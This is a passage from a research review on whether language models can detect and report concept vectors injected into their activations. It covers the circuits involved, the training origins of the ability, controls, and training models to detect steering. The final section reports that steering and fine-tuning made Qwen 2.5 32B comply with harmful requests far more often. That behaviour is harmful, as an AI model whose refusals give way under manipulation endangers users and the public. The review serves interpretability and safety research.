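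Evidence carriers mostly sit in earlier layers, starting right after the injection. Each becomes more active as a particular kind of vector gets stronger. Some respond to terms from a subject, such as geology when the concept is granite, while others respond to interjections in informal writing. When their output suppresses the gates enough, the model no longer defaults to "No" and can report an injection.

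An invented example with two carriers and one gate shows how this works. Let s be the strength of the injection, with a negative value for a reversed vector:

carrier 1 = max(0, s)

carrier 2 = max(0, −s)

gate = max(0, 10 − 2 × carrier 1 − 2 × carrier 2)

Suppose the model outputs "no" whenever the gate is above 5. Without an injection, the gate is at 10. An injection at s = 2 lowers it to 6, so the model still outputs "no". An injection at either s = 4 or s = −4 lowers it to 2, and the model outputs "yes".

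Macar and colleagues tested the real features by moving their values between runs with and without an injection:

| Intervention | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|
| Injected run, layer 45 MLP output set to its uninjected average | 39.0% | 24.2% |
| Injected run, top 200 gates set to their uninjected values | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| Ordinary run, gates set to their injected values | about 0% | up to 25.1% |
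| Injected run, 441,000 carriers set to their uninjected values | 38.6% | 13.8% |
| Ordinary run, carriers set to their injected values | about 0% | about 10.5% |

The evidence for the gates is strong, because a few hundred features control most of the reports. By comparison, the 200 features that most promote "Yes" had no measurable effect. "Evidence carrier" describes a tendency spread over much of the network more than a distinct part of it, because the 441,000 carriers are about 7% of all the features in the layers after the injection, and Macar and colleagues selected them partly because their activity tracked detection. Ablating the main gate's carriers roughly doubled that gate's activity, which directly supports the link between the two groups.

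The gates have much less influence on whether the model can name the concept. Macar and colleagues started the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought. The model then named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% of the time with the gates set to their uninjected values.

### More than a push toward "yes"

A simpler explanation would be that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that makes the model say yes. To test this, Macar and colleagues divided the concepts into 242 that the model detected in at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often. Subtracting the average vectors of the two groups gives a direction d, and every concept vector can then be written as

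v = p × d + r

where p is the amount along d and r is everything else. If only p mattered, swapping it between the groups would swap their detection rates, and swapping r would change nothing. In fact, both swaps had similar effects:

| Concepts | Original vector | p from the other group | r from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Rarely detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

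A second test used pairs of concepts A and B, injecting A − B in some trials and B − A in others. These vectors are opposites, so a single "yes" direction could favor at most one of them. But both vectors triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of often-detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of rarely detected ones. A detector that measured distance along one axis, regardless of sign, could also produce this result. The swaps count against that explanation because r also matters.

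The direction d still has a substantial influence, and it seems to have little to do with monitoring. The logit lens links it to words like "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. Steering ordinary answers along it makes them more enthusiastic and assertive. Garlic may therefore be easier to detect than irony partly because its vector makes the model's answers more assertive. A concept's position along d accounts for 31% of the variation in detection rates, while the activity of later features accounts for 62%.

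### Where the ability comes from

Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, its answer was yes in 42% of trials without an injection and in 40% to 42% of trials with one. In the finished model, the rates are 0% and 38%. Training therefore eliminated the false alarms but hardly changed the rate of yes answers in trials with an injection.

Macar and colleagues looked for the responsible stage in OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers publish a copy of the model from each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, didn't help. The model then said yes less often with an injection than without one. It first told the two apart after direct preference optimization (DPO), a kind of contrastive training. Each DPO example has a preferred response and a rejected one, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second:

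loss = −log σ(β × [gain of preferred response − gain of rejected response])

A response's gain is the change in its log probability since this stage began, β scales the difference between the two responses' gains, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss starts at −log σ(0) = 0.69. With β = 0.1, it falls to −log σ(1) = 0.31 if the preferred response gains 5 and the rejected one loses 5.

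To find out which part of DPO matters, they retrained the supervised version of OLMo in several ways on the same 5,000 pairs. The table gives the share of yes answers with an injection minus the share without one:

| Further training | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO, ignoring the starting model's probabilities | +12.8 |
| A different contrastive loss | +14.3 |
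| DPO, preferred and rejected assigned at random | +0.6 |
| DPO, preferred and rejected reversed | −21.8 |
| Imitating the preferred responses | −13.5 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | −15.6 |

The comparison between a better and a worse response evidently matters much more than the subject of the pairs, since training on any one of eight domains, including mathematics, code and safety, produced a positive difference. The model can't have learned from examples of injections, because the pairs are ordinary preference data.

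Macar and colleagues did not find out why comparisons have this effect. Learning to reject bad responses may give the model a reliable default of "No" that an injection can then disrupt, which would fit the Gemma figures. The main gate responds much more weakly to injections in the base version of Gemma. Macar and colleagues measured this with transcoders built for the finished model, which may fit the base version poorly, but they also found no comparable circuit in the base version when they replaced whole MLP outputs.

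The effect in these experiments was also small. DPO on the base version of Gemma produced a difference of at most 4.6 points, which disappeared at higher values of β. The difference in Google's finished model was 38.2 points, so Google's training must contribute something that this short DPO training lacks.

### Getting more reports out of the model

Chat models often deny having thoughts or internal states, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this habit suppresses true reports. They ablated Gemma's refusal directions, one per layer, and used a weaker injection because the altered model became incoherent at the usual strength. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The share of trials in which the model also named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Four other models also improved, though OLMo improved least. Ablating random directions didn't help. Lindsey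 had similarly found that some older Claude models did better on introspective tasks when trained to avoid refusals.

Even a modest false-alarm rate matters if injections are rare. When half of all trials contain one, a yes from the altered model is right 90% of the time:

63.8 / (63.8 + 7.3) = 90%

If only one trial in 100 contains an injection, a yes is right just 8% of the time:

(0.01 × 63.8) / (0.01 × 63.8 + 0.99 × 7.3) = 8%

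The habit of denial seems separate from the gates, because the gates respond to injections in much the same way after the ablation. Preference training that favored affirming internal states over denying them also increased detection in most of the models, with few false alarms. Training the models to sound emotional mostly added false alarms.

Macar and colleagues got the largest improvement by training a single bias vector and adding it to the output of layer 29's MLP on every trial. They trained it on 400 concepts. On 100 others, detection rose by 75 percentage points and detection with correct naming rose by 55, still without false alarms. The vector is the same with or without an injection, so the information that distinguishes the two cases has to come from processing the model already does. This supports the conclusion that the ordinary model detects more than it reports. The vector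 appears to work partly by biasing the model toward answering "yes" and suppressing the main gate.

### Asking where instead of whether

Yes-or-no questions are a poor test for small models. According to *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), injections make small open models more likely to answer yes to any question, including whether the Moon is made of green cheese, and this bias fully explains their apparent detections. The ten-position task in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, by Zou, Sun and colleagues, avoids this problem.

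Each position holds a labeled word, and the model must answer with a label, or with "none" if there was no injection. The researchers read the answer from the logits for its first token, so the model can't react to its own text and no second model has to judge the reply. They used digits, letters and number words as labels, in order and shuffled. The table averages over these six versions:

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
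|---|---|---|---|
| Right position, with an injection | 54% | 44% | 66% |
| "None", without an injection | 89% | 63% | 88% |

Guessing would score 10%. Llama has a serious weakness that its average does not show. With shuffled digits, it named a position in 87% of the prompts that had no injection.

The accuracy figures are for favorable conditions. Zou and colleagues screened each model's English vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts that the model located best. They also used disturbances three to six times the length of the original activation, in the first few layers. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Gemma-3-27B reported injections only a fifth the length of the activation.

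### Heads that decide whether and heads that decide where

Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads that influence the answers. They searched the middle layers of each model for the sets of 32 heads, which they call gate heads, that most influence whether the model names any position. One or two heads in a later layer, the router heads, had the most influence on which position it names.

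| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No injection: names a position** | 11% | 37% | 12% |
| Gate heads given their injected output | 42% | 69% | 63% |
| **Injection: answers "none"** | 38% | 25% | 24% |
| Gate heads given their uninjected output | 82% | 61% | 81% |
| The same, with router heads given injected output | 76% | 54% | 74% |

As the last row shows, the models mostly answered "none" even when the router heads supplied a location, because the gate heads carried no sign of an injection.

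In the crossed intervention, the researchers started from a run without an injection. They replaced the gate heads' output with their output from a run with an injection at one position, say 3, and the router heads' output with theirs from a run with an injection at another, say 7. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in only 3% to 5%. Most of the other answers were "none". The gate heads therefore affect whether the model reports an injection but have little effect on which position it names.

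Forcing the router heads to attend to a different position also changed the models' answers. Qwen named the new position in 63% of trials and Llama in 70%. Gemma named it in only 36% and still named the true position in 28%, so it must have another source of information about location.

The gate heads also help explain why models locate some concepts better than others. How strongly a head attends to a position depends on how well its query matches the key stored there. Concepts that the models located well changed the keys only 8% to 22% more than poorly located concepts did, but the queries matched those changes 20% to 80% more strongly. Whether a model reports a disturbance therefore depends heavily on the disturbance's direction as well as its size.

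These heads are less important in Llama. The injection changes each gate head's output, and removing the five largest components of each change reduced accuracy from 48% to 5% in Qwen and from 84% to 14% in Gemma, but only from 69% to 57% in Llama.

### One circuit or two?

The two teams use "gate" for nearly opposite things. Macar and colleagues' gate features support the answer "No", and an injection makes them less active. Zou and colleagues' gate heads pass on a signal that an injection occurred, so they are more like evidence carriers.

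The teams also disagree about attention, since Macar and colleagues found no single head that mattered. The difference between the tasks could explain this. In the yes-or-no test, the injection continues while the model answers, so the vector is present at the position where the answer forms. In the ten-word task, the vector is present only at an earlier word, and only attention can carry information from there to the answer. The two mechanisms could therefore be parts of one process, in which attention heads collect the signal and MLP layers turn it into an answer. To test this, researchers could run the ten-word task on Gemma3-27B, replace the attention heads' output with their output from a run without the injection, and check whether the gate features reactivate.

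*Did I See It or Think It?* provides separate evidence that a model can detect an injected thought but fail to report it. When the question about injected thoughts came before the question about what it saw in an image, Gemma-3-27B reported none. The researchers then added a direction at layer 45 that separates trials leaning toward yes from trials leaning toward no. Reports rose to 80% of trials, and the model named the right concept as a thought in 39%. But under the standard prompt, adding the same direction caused false alarms in 83% of trials without an injection.

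A circuit that reports injected states may not be the one that reports natural states. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report values from their own computation, such as how active a particular neuron is. Models trained only on natural values predicted them well, but often failed when the researchers set the neuron to a different value, because they had learned to infer the value from related signals. Training on altered values as well largely fixed this. The resulting models used overlapping but distinct sets of attention heads for natural and altered values, and many of the heads for altered values attended to the neuron's position only when the researchers had changed its value.

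### Does detection change anything besides the answer?

Both circuits help produce the model's answer about injections, but neither team tested whether they also help it counteract one. The gates in Gemma3-27B are in the last third of the layers and promote "No" in many contexts. Quieting them makes a denial less likely, but nothing suggests that it weakens the injected vector or brings an off-topic answer back to its topic. The carriers could have wider effects because any later layer can use their output.

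The bias vector greatly increases reports, so it can partly test whether better reporting comes with better self-monitoring in general. Macar and colleagues found that two other abilities got worse with the vector. The model recognized 16% of the answers that someone else had written for it, down from 36%. When a hint changed its answer to a multiple-choice question, it mentioned the hint in 22% of cases on one benchmark, down from 38%. Jailbreaks worked about as often as before. The vector also halved the length of the model's reasoning, probably because they had trained the vector on short, confident replies, and the shorter reasoning may have hidden some benefit. They did not measure whether the model became harder to steer.

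There is little sign that the ability to report an injection protects Gemma-3-27B from its effects during ordinary tasks. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, the model captioned photographs while the researchers injected a vector for an object that was not in the picture. Adding the vector while the model wrote put the object into 5% of captions at the strength that worked best for reports, and into 42% at twice that strength. Adding it where the model processes the image put the object into 87%. The researchers did not ask the model about injected thoughts in this test, so the reporting circuit may have been inactive.

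A more direct experiment would steer the model off topic during an ordinary task while holding the gate features at the values they take without injection. If the answers drifted no further than when the gates could respond, the gates would affect only what the model reports. If the answers drifted further, the gates would also help the model resist the steering.

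## Are the reports about internal states or about anything unusual?

Researchers have traced circuits that explain how a model comes to report an injected thought, but not whether the report is about the model's internal state. The injection might make the model say yes to any question, or the model might be reacting to anything unusual, including an odd prompt.

### A push toward "yes"

Hahami and colleagues looked for a general push toward "yes" in Llama-3.1-8B. They injected a concept vector at the tokens of one sentence, asked whether the model had detected an injected thought there, and measured how far the injection moved the answer:

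shift = [logit(yes) − logit(no)] with injection − [logit(yes) − logit(no)] without

If a positive shift counts as a detection, the model detected 97% of the strongest injections at the first layer. But the same injections also moved its answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer is no. The average shift was 3.22 for those questions and 3.19 for the question about injected thoughts. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. The model would usually still have answered no, because the difference between the two logits was −3.96 without an injection:

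−3.96 + 3.19 = −0.77

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* reports the same correlation, but it is not an independent replication, since three of the same researchers produced it using the same model, layers and strengths.

Larger models mostly pass this kind of control. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, asked Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B twenty questions whose answer is no, with 750 steered trials per question. Excluding questions that a model got wrong without steering, each model said yes in more than 3% of trials on only one question. Qwen said it had a special interest in fruits in 23% of trials, and Llama said yes in 11% when asked whether snakes have eyelids.

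Firm answers are hard to change, so these rates could hide a bias. The logit lens is more sensitive. It shows that injections mostly lowered the odds of "yes" on the control questions or left them unchanged, but often raised them at least tenfold on the question about injected thoughts, even in trials where the model still answered no.

Controls closer to the original prompt are harder to pass. Lederman and Mahowald kept the experimental framing and changed what the model had to detect. At one setting, steered Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts in itself more often than it made either of these claims, but a readiness to agree with strange claims in this kind of prompt probably explains some of those reports.

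Lederman and Mahowald also showed the steered models a transcript of another model and asked whether someone had injected a thought into that model. At many layers, the steered models answered yes about the other model as often as about themselves. At some early layers, they answered yes about the other model much less often than about themselves, and an earlier version of the paper took this as evidence that models have direct access to their own states. But the transcript also made the prompt longer. When Lederman and Mahowald asked the models about themselves in a similarly long prompt, yes answers fell by about as much, and the researchers lost confidence in their interpretation.

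Questions about location avoid this bias. Llama-3.1-8B, whose yes-or-no answers contained no usable information, could pick the injected sentence out of ten with up to 88% accuracy and tell which of two sentences had the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after the first few layers. Results from a stricter location task in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, which allows the answer "none", are consistent with these findings.

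### When the vector supplies the answer

If a model says yes for some other reason and the injected vector then supplies the concept's name, the answer looks like an accurate report. Hahami and colleagues use Morris and Plunkett's term "causal bypassing" for this, meaning that the injection produces the right words without relying on any awareness of the state. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, calls it first-order leakage and adds a related problem, which is that an injection that is still active can change how the model represents the question, so that it answers a slightly different one.

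When Lederman and Mahowald stopped injecting the vector before Qwen answered, detection hardly changed. But for injections at layer 50 or later, the model mentioned the right concept much less often. The model therefore needed the vector to be active during its answer to name many of the concepts, but not to detect the injections.

Another test is to make the same injection without asking about injected thoughts. *Did I See It or Think It?* compares the standard question with a request for the first word that comes to mind:

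| Model | Reports an injection | Names the concept as an injected thought | Names it as the first word that comes to mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 28.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.7% | 21.3% |

Asking about thoughts made correct names rarer in the three Qwen models but almost ten times as common in Gemma. Because they became rarer in the Qwen models, leakage could account for all the correct names there.

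Gemma's result is the best evidence against leakage as a full explanation, but it depends on a single comparison prompt. Models' answers to requests for a word are very sensitive to how the request is worded. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen3-235B, without any injection, answers "apple" with 97% probability when asked to name a word and 2% when asked for the first word that comes to mind. Gemma might have named the injected concept more often if the request had been worded differently.

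### Detecting that something happened, but not what

Lederman and Mahowald mainly claim that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that models detect that something happened but not what it was. They injected 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers and Llama in 32%, but neither named the right concept in more than 14%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but with only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, Qwen's true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%.

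Of the 4,733 wrong concepts Qwen named, 3,542 were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Even excluding "apple", the wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts Lederman and Mahowald injected.

The timing of the guesses fits the same account. In Qwen, wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 when it was at layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model detects an anomaly, then falls back on a default guess unless continued steering pushes it toward the injected concept.

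They also separated detection from naming by changing the model's first reply, which comes before the question, from "Ok." to the concept itself, such as "Bread." This raised Qwen's rate of correct names by up to 18 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11, and still caused no false alarms.

The wrong guesses are weaker evidence than they seem. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a mechanism sensitive to content would produce near misses, such as "rain" for "snow". But they instructed the grader to count related concepts as correct and to mark only clearly unrelated ones as wrong, so the wrong guesses were bound to look unrelated. The large number of "apple" guesses is more convincing, because it shows how often the injected concept had no visible influence on the guess.

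Information about an injected concept can also remain in a model without appearing in its answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues recovered about one bit of information about the concept from a smaller Qwen model after switching the vector off. Lederman and Mahowald reply that such traces may persist even if the reporting mechanism can't access them. "Content-agnostic" detection also can't mean that every vector is equally detectable, because Gemma3-27B always detected the vector for "garlic" and never the one for "silk". In *Did I See It or Think It?*, it reported none of 150 random vectors.

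Lederman and Mahowald don't see their result as evidence against introspection. They compare it to an influential account of human self-knowledge by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), which they read as saying that people detect something unusual happening in their own thinking, then make up an explanation of what it is. On this view, a model that detects an internal change and guesses "apple" has introspected, though not very informatively.

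### Prompts that imitate an injection

Singh and colleagues question whether models detect internal changes as such. In the usual experiment, every trial with an injection is also one in which the model's state is unusual, so a correct "yes" could reflect either fact. They therefore added a condition in which the text is unusual but nothing is injected into the activations. At the start of the prompt, they told the model that it was obsessed with a concept such as sushi, that nothing else mattered and that it must work the concept into every reply.

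In the two-way version, the model could answer only that someone had injected a thought or that nobody had. The table shows how often three of the models reported an injection:

| Model | Nothing done | Vector injected | Obsessive prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 36% | 33% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 11% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Gemma reported an injection over four times as often after the obsessive prompt as after a real injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which detected real injections best, also falsely reported injections after obsessive prompts.

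These mistakes have an innocent explanation too. The prompt included an instruction to mention sushi, and the model could follow it by reporting an injected thought about sushi. The two-way version also gave the model no accurate way to describe what had happened.

The three-way version did, by adding a manipulated prompt as a third answer. With the more favorable of two wordings, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows:

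| What happened | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Vector injected | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Obsessive prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because the model labeled real injections "injected thought" and "manipulated prompt" about equally often. With the other wording, it did no better than chance overall and favored "injected thought". Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

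But the table doesn't look like the work of a detector that responds to anything odd. Such a detector should respond to the obsessive prompt, and Llama usually answered that nothing had happened. It was more than twice as likely to answer "injected thought" after an injection as after an obsessive prompt. If the three conditions are equally common, that answer is right more often than the 33% expected by chance:

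40 / (40 + 17 + 12) = 58%

The low score on obsessive prompts is also poor evidence about introspection. The manipulation was visible in the prompt, so Llama could have identified it just by reading. Its failure to do so suggests that it had trouble with the task itself.

Singh and colleagues also may not have tested Gemma at its best. They got their 11% by injecting at layer 8, but Macar and colleagues found that the same model reported 38% of injections at layer 37, which Singh and colleagues skipped in their search.

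In other experiments, however, Gemma does confuse what it sees with what was injected. With one wording of the prompt in *Did I See It or Think It?*, it reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects with no injection, naming associations with the picture, such as "loyalty" for a dog. It also made the opposite error when the image was blank, reporting the injected concept as something it saw in 23% of trials at the usual injection strength and 51% at double that strength.

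A model can have access to a signal and still be confused about where it came from. People sometimes mistake something they imagined for something they saw, and they are still aware of the image. Singh and colleagues write that a real monitor could represent the content of its states without knowing where that content came from, and that a model could learn to recognize injections without monitoring itself at all. Their experiments therefore cast doubt on claims that models detect injections specifically but, as they acknowledge, don't show that models lack introspection.

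### Privileged access and second-order computation

The philosophical part of their argument sets two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, meaning the report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain. Concept injection meets this condition by design, because the input text is the same with and without the vector.

The second condition is second-order computation. The model must form a representation of its own representations, such as "my normal state has been altered", and the report must come from that representation. Every answer a transformer gives depends on its activations, so dependence on them isn't enough. A model that labels a film review as positive uses its internal representation of sentiment, but this isn't introspection. Singh and colleagues compare this to the difference between an ordinary program, which uses the values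 in its memory, and a reflective program, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions.

The location task shows how far apart the two conditions can be. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, injected vectors into one of nine sentences at the first layer of OLMo 3 32B, using versions of the model saved during its training. They compared the model's answers with those of a linear probe, a simple classifier that they trained on its activations:

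| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 37.2% | not reported |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe's 37.2% accuracy on the untrained network is well above chance, since a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 11.3%. Even an untrained network therefore contains some information about which sentence was disturbed. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model could succeed at this task by using an easily available signal, without any broader ability to inspect its own computation, but they didn't show that the model uses the same signal as the probe. The injected vectors were also four times as long as a typical activation, and the released model's accuracy was only 37.7% when they were injected at layer 6.

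Singh and colleagues suggest three criteria for stronger evidence. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to different kinds of abnormality. Other parts of the model should use it, for example to express less confidence. It should also be distinguishable from the cue that triggers it, such as an unusually long activation vector.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* offers some evidence on whether the reports are about internal states. Training a one-billion-parameter Llama to locate injections raised its average accuracy from 9.6% to 60.6%. On a task it was not trained for, comparing the strengths of two injections, its average accuracy rose from 30% to at most 52%, where guessing would give 50%. It reached 100% at the best combinations of layer and strength, so some of what it learned did transfer, but not reliably. The models that Tang and colleagues trained only on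 natural neuron values showed a similar limit when the researchers altered those values.

### Matching the disruption as well as the length

Random vectors are the usual check on whether a model responds to a concept or to any disturbance. Most studies give the random vector the same length as the concept vector, but the two can have very different effects. Suppose a model would normally write "shelf" with 88% probability and "butter" with 12%. A concept vector reverses these probabilities, while a random vector of the same length changes them only to 80% and 20%. The size of the change can be measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the old distribution P and the new one Q:

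JS = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), with M = (P + Q)/2

The divergence is 0.47 bits for the concept vector and 0.01 bits for the random one. A model that reports only the concept vector might therefore be responding to the greater disruption. An impact-matched control lengthens the random vector until the two divergences are equal.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) includes this control in its tests of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. Matching the random vectors to the interventions by how much they disrupted the output worked only for Qwen2.5-7B. For Mistral-7B, the random vectors were about 40% more disruptive, and for the other six models they had a fixed length.

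The stricter control was unnecessary because none of the models could tell an altered run from an unaltered one. In 11,216 pairs of runs from Qwen and Mistral, the altered run received the higher detection score 50.07% of the time, counting ties as half. A linear probe identified the altered runs with 96% accuracy in Qwen and 75% in Mistral. Qwen always answered that nothing had changed, but was less confident in that answer when something had. Comparing confidence instead of answers raised the rate at which the altered run scored higher from 50% to 64.7%. The interventions did not represent concepts, so these results provide little evidence about whether the models could name a concept.

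In the November 2026 study of pain directions, Ferrara matched the random vectors' impact to within 3% and checked for leakage by having the model judge the tone of a neutral passage by someone else while the vector was still active. Under the strongest pain vector, Llama-3.1-8B named pain in 37.8% of reports about itself and 38.3% of judgments about the passage. Its apparent self-reports were therefore no more than the steering would produce on any subject. At this strength, most of the reports were broken text that another model had to classify, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

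Fear gave a different result in some models. Qwen2.5-7B named it in 37% of reports about itself and 8% of judgments about the passage. Across models and strengths, six of the 20 comparisons for fear and sadness showed the emotion named more often in self-reports than in judgments about the passage, and two, both for sadness, showed it named less often. Leakage into all judgments about emotion can't explain the six, but asking about the model's own state may also make some emotion words more likely than asking about a passage does.

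Neither study applied impact-matched vectors to a model that reliably reports injections. Gemma-3-27B reported 45% of concept vectors and no random vectors of the same relative length, but the random vectors may have disrupted it less. Repeating that experiment with concept and random vectors matched for impact would show whether Gemma responds to concepts or to the amount of disruption.

### What is left to argue about

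Experiments can test most of these objections. They can show whether an injection shifts answers to unrelated questions, whether the injected vector itself supplies the name the model reports, and whether a prompt or an equally disruptive random vector produces the same report. Results differ between models, so a negative result in Llama-3.1-8B doesn't refute a positive one in Claude.

The rest of the dispute is about what counts as introspection. Suppose everyone agreed that a model contains a feature that responds to unusual activations, whatever their cause, and makes the model report an injected thought. Lederman and Mahowald would call this introspection without content. It would meet Ferrara's minimal definition of second-order access if the report carried information about the change that wasn't in the prompt or the visible output, even if the model had merely learned to associate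 the change with the report. Singh and colleagues would want evidence that the feature represents the model's state as a state. They say they don't attribute this strong notion to the researchers they criticize, who define introspection by what a model can do. They also acknowledge that some philosophers think people know their own minds by inference, much as they know other people's, and that models could meet this standard more easily.

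More trials of the injected-thought test won't settle that disagreement, but researchers can test some consequences of even the strong notion. If the feature only changes answers to questions about injected thoughts, there is little reason to call it a monitor. There would be more reason if the model also used the feature to lower its confidence or change course when nobody had asked about an injection.

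## Does noticing a disturbance help a model resist it?

Few models report injections often enough to show whether noticing one would help them resist it. Rivera and Africa therefore trained seven open chat models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to detect steering. They then tested five of the models, and all five had become easier to steer, though much of that effect may come from damage that the training did to them.

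### Teaching a model to detect steering

Rivera and Africa injected one of 500 concept vectors about two-thirds of the way through the layers in half of the detection examples, and taught the model to name the concept. The other half included prompts with no injection and prompts with a random vector of the same length, and they taught the model to report no injected thought for both. They mixed in an equal amount of ordinary instruction data to preserve the model's other abilities. They kept the original weights fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones. Training took about four hours on a single GPU.

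They expected the training to work because activations normally vary much more in some directions than in others. A push in a direction where they rarely vary should stand out. For a steering vector v and steering strength α, the signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = α × √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much activations normally vary in each direction. Take the two-number model from the closet example, and suppose that across ordinary prompts the number for cooking has a standard deviation of 2 and the number for storage has one of 0.5. The corresponding variances are 4 and 0.25. A vector of length 1 along cooking gives √(1/4) = 0.5, and one along storage gives √(1/0.25) = 2. If a detector raises an alarm whenever its reading is two standard deviations above normal, it has false alarms 2.3% of the time and catches this share of injections:

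| Steering strength α | Push along cooking | Push along storage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 16% |
| 1 | 7% | 50% |
| 2 | 16% | 98% |

After training, Gemma 2 9B's detection rate rose similarly steeply with injection strength, from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. This only weakly supports the formula, because almost any detector with a threshold would do better as the signal got stronger. The formula also describes an ideal detector that knows both the injected direction and the normal activation for the prompt, whereas a language model has to learn to approximate both.

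The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections of concepts that were not in its training data, and named 71.2% of them correctly. Four others detected 85% to 95%, but DeepSeek 7B detected 50% and Llama 3 8B 43%. Before the training, no model detected more than about 8%. The main test had no false alarms in 125 trials without an injection, so the true false-alarm rate could be about 2%. In a separate test that varied where in the prompt the vector was injected, Gemma had false alarms in 4% to 6% of trials without an injection.

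The detectors work only for vectors that resemble the ones in training. Rivera and Africa built vectors for the same concepts in other ways and scaled them all to the same length:

| How they built the vector | Cosine similarity to the training type | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages (as in training) | 1.00 | 89% |
| Difference between geometric medians | 0.94 | 96% |
| Logistic regression classifier | 0.86 | 91% |
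| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

They conclude that the model has learned to recognize certain directions and does not respond to anomalies in general. This is true of the trained model, but the training partly guaranteed that result by teaching the model to answer "no" when the injected vector was random.

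### A shared direction for "I detect something"

To find the mechanism, Rivera and Africa followed the disturbance through the layers of Gemma 2 9B, comparing the residual stream with and without the injection. At layer 28, where they injected the vectors, the disturbances for different concepts pointed in different directions. By layer 41, the last one, they had all rotated toward a common direction. Their average cosine similarity to that direction rose steadily across the layers, from about 0.2 to about 0.75.

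Multiplying the injected vector by a fixed matrix and adding a constant predicted the rotated disturbance well for new concepts (a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.44 for rescaling the vector). When the researchers skipped the layers in between and added this predicted disturbance directly at layer 41, the probability of a report was 0.503, almost the same as after a normal injection (0.502). Adding the original vector at layer 41 gave 0.326, slightly below the 0.348 with no injection. So the model's reports depend on what the intervening layers turn the vector into. No small group of attention heads was necessary, and removing the five most important heads in any layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%.

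The untrained Gemma rotates injected vectors in a similarly regular way, but toward a different direction that does not produce reports. Training seems to have redirected an existing process.

### Easier to steer

For the main test of resistance, Rivera and Africa took 150 factual questions and steered each model toward a particular wrong answer. They averaged the results over six steering strengths:

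| Model | Injections detected after training | Gives the steered wrong answer, original model | Gives the steered wrong answer, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |

They also steered Qwen 2.5 32B toward complying with 100 harmful requests:

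| Steering strength | Original model complies | Trained model complies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 23% |
| 4 | 2% | 34% |
| 8 | 4% | 37% |
| 16 | 13% | 49% |
| 32 | 19% | 55% |

Something other than detection is involved, because in the row without steering the trained model complied with 23% of the harmful requests when there was nothing to detect. Rivera and Africa attribute this to the training itself, and cite earlier work in which even light, harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals. That initial difference doesn't explain the whole gap between the models, because the strongest steering added 32 points to the trained model's compliance and only 18 to the original's. But a model whose refusals are already weaker may also be easier to steer into complying.

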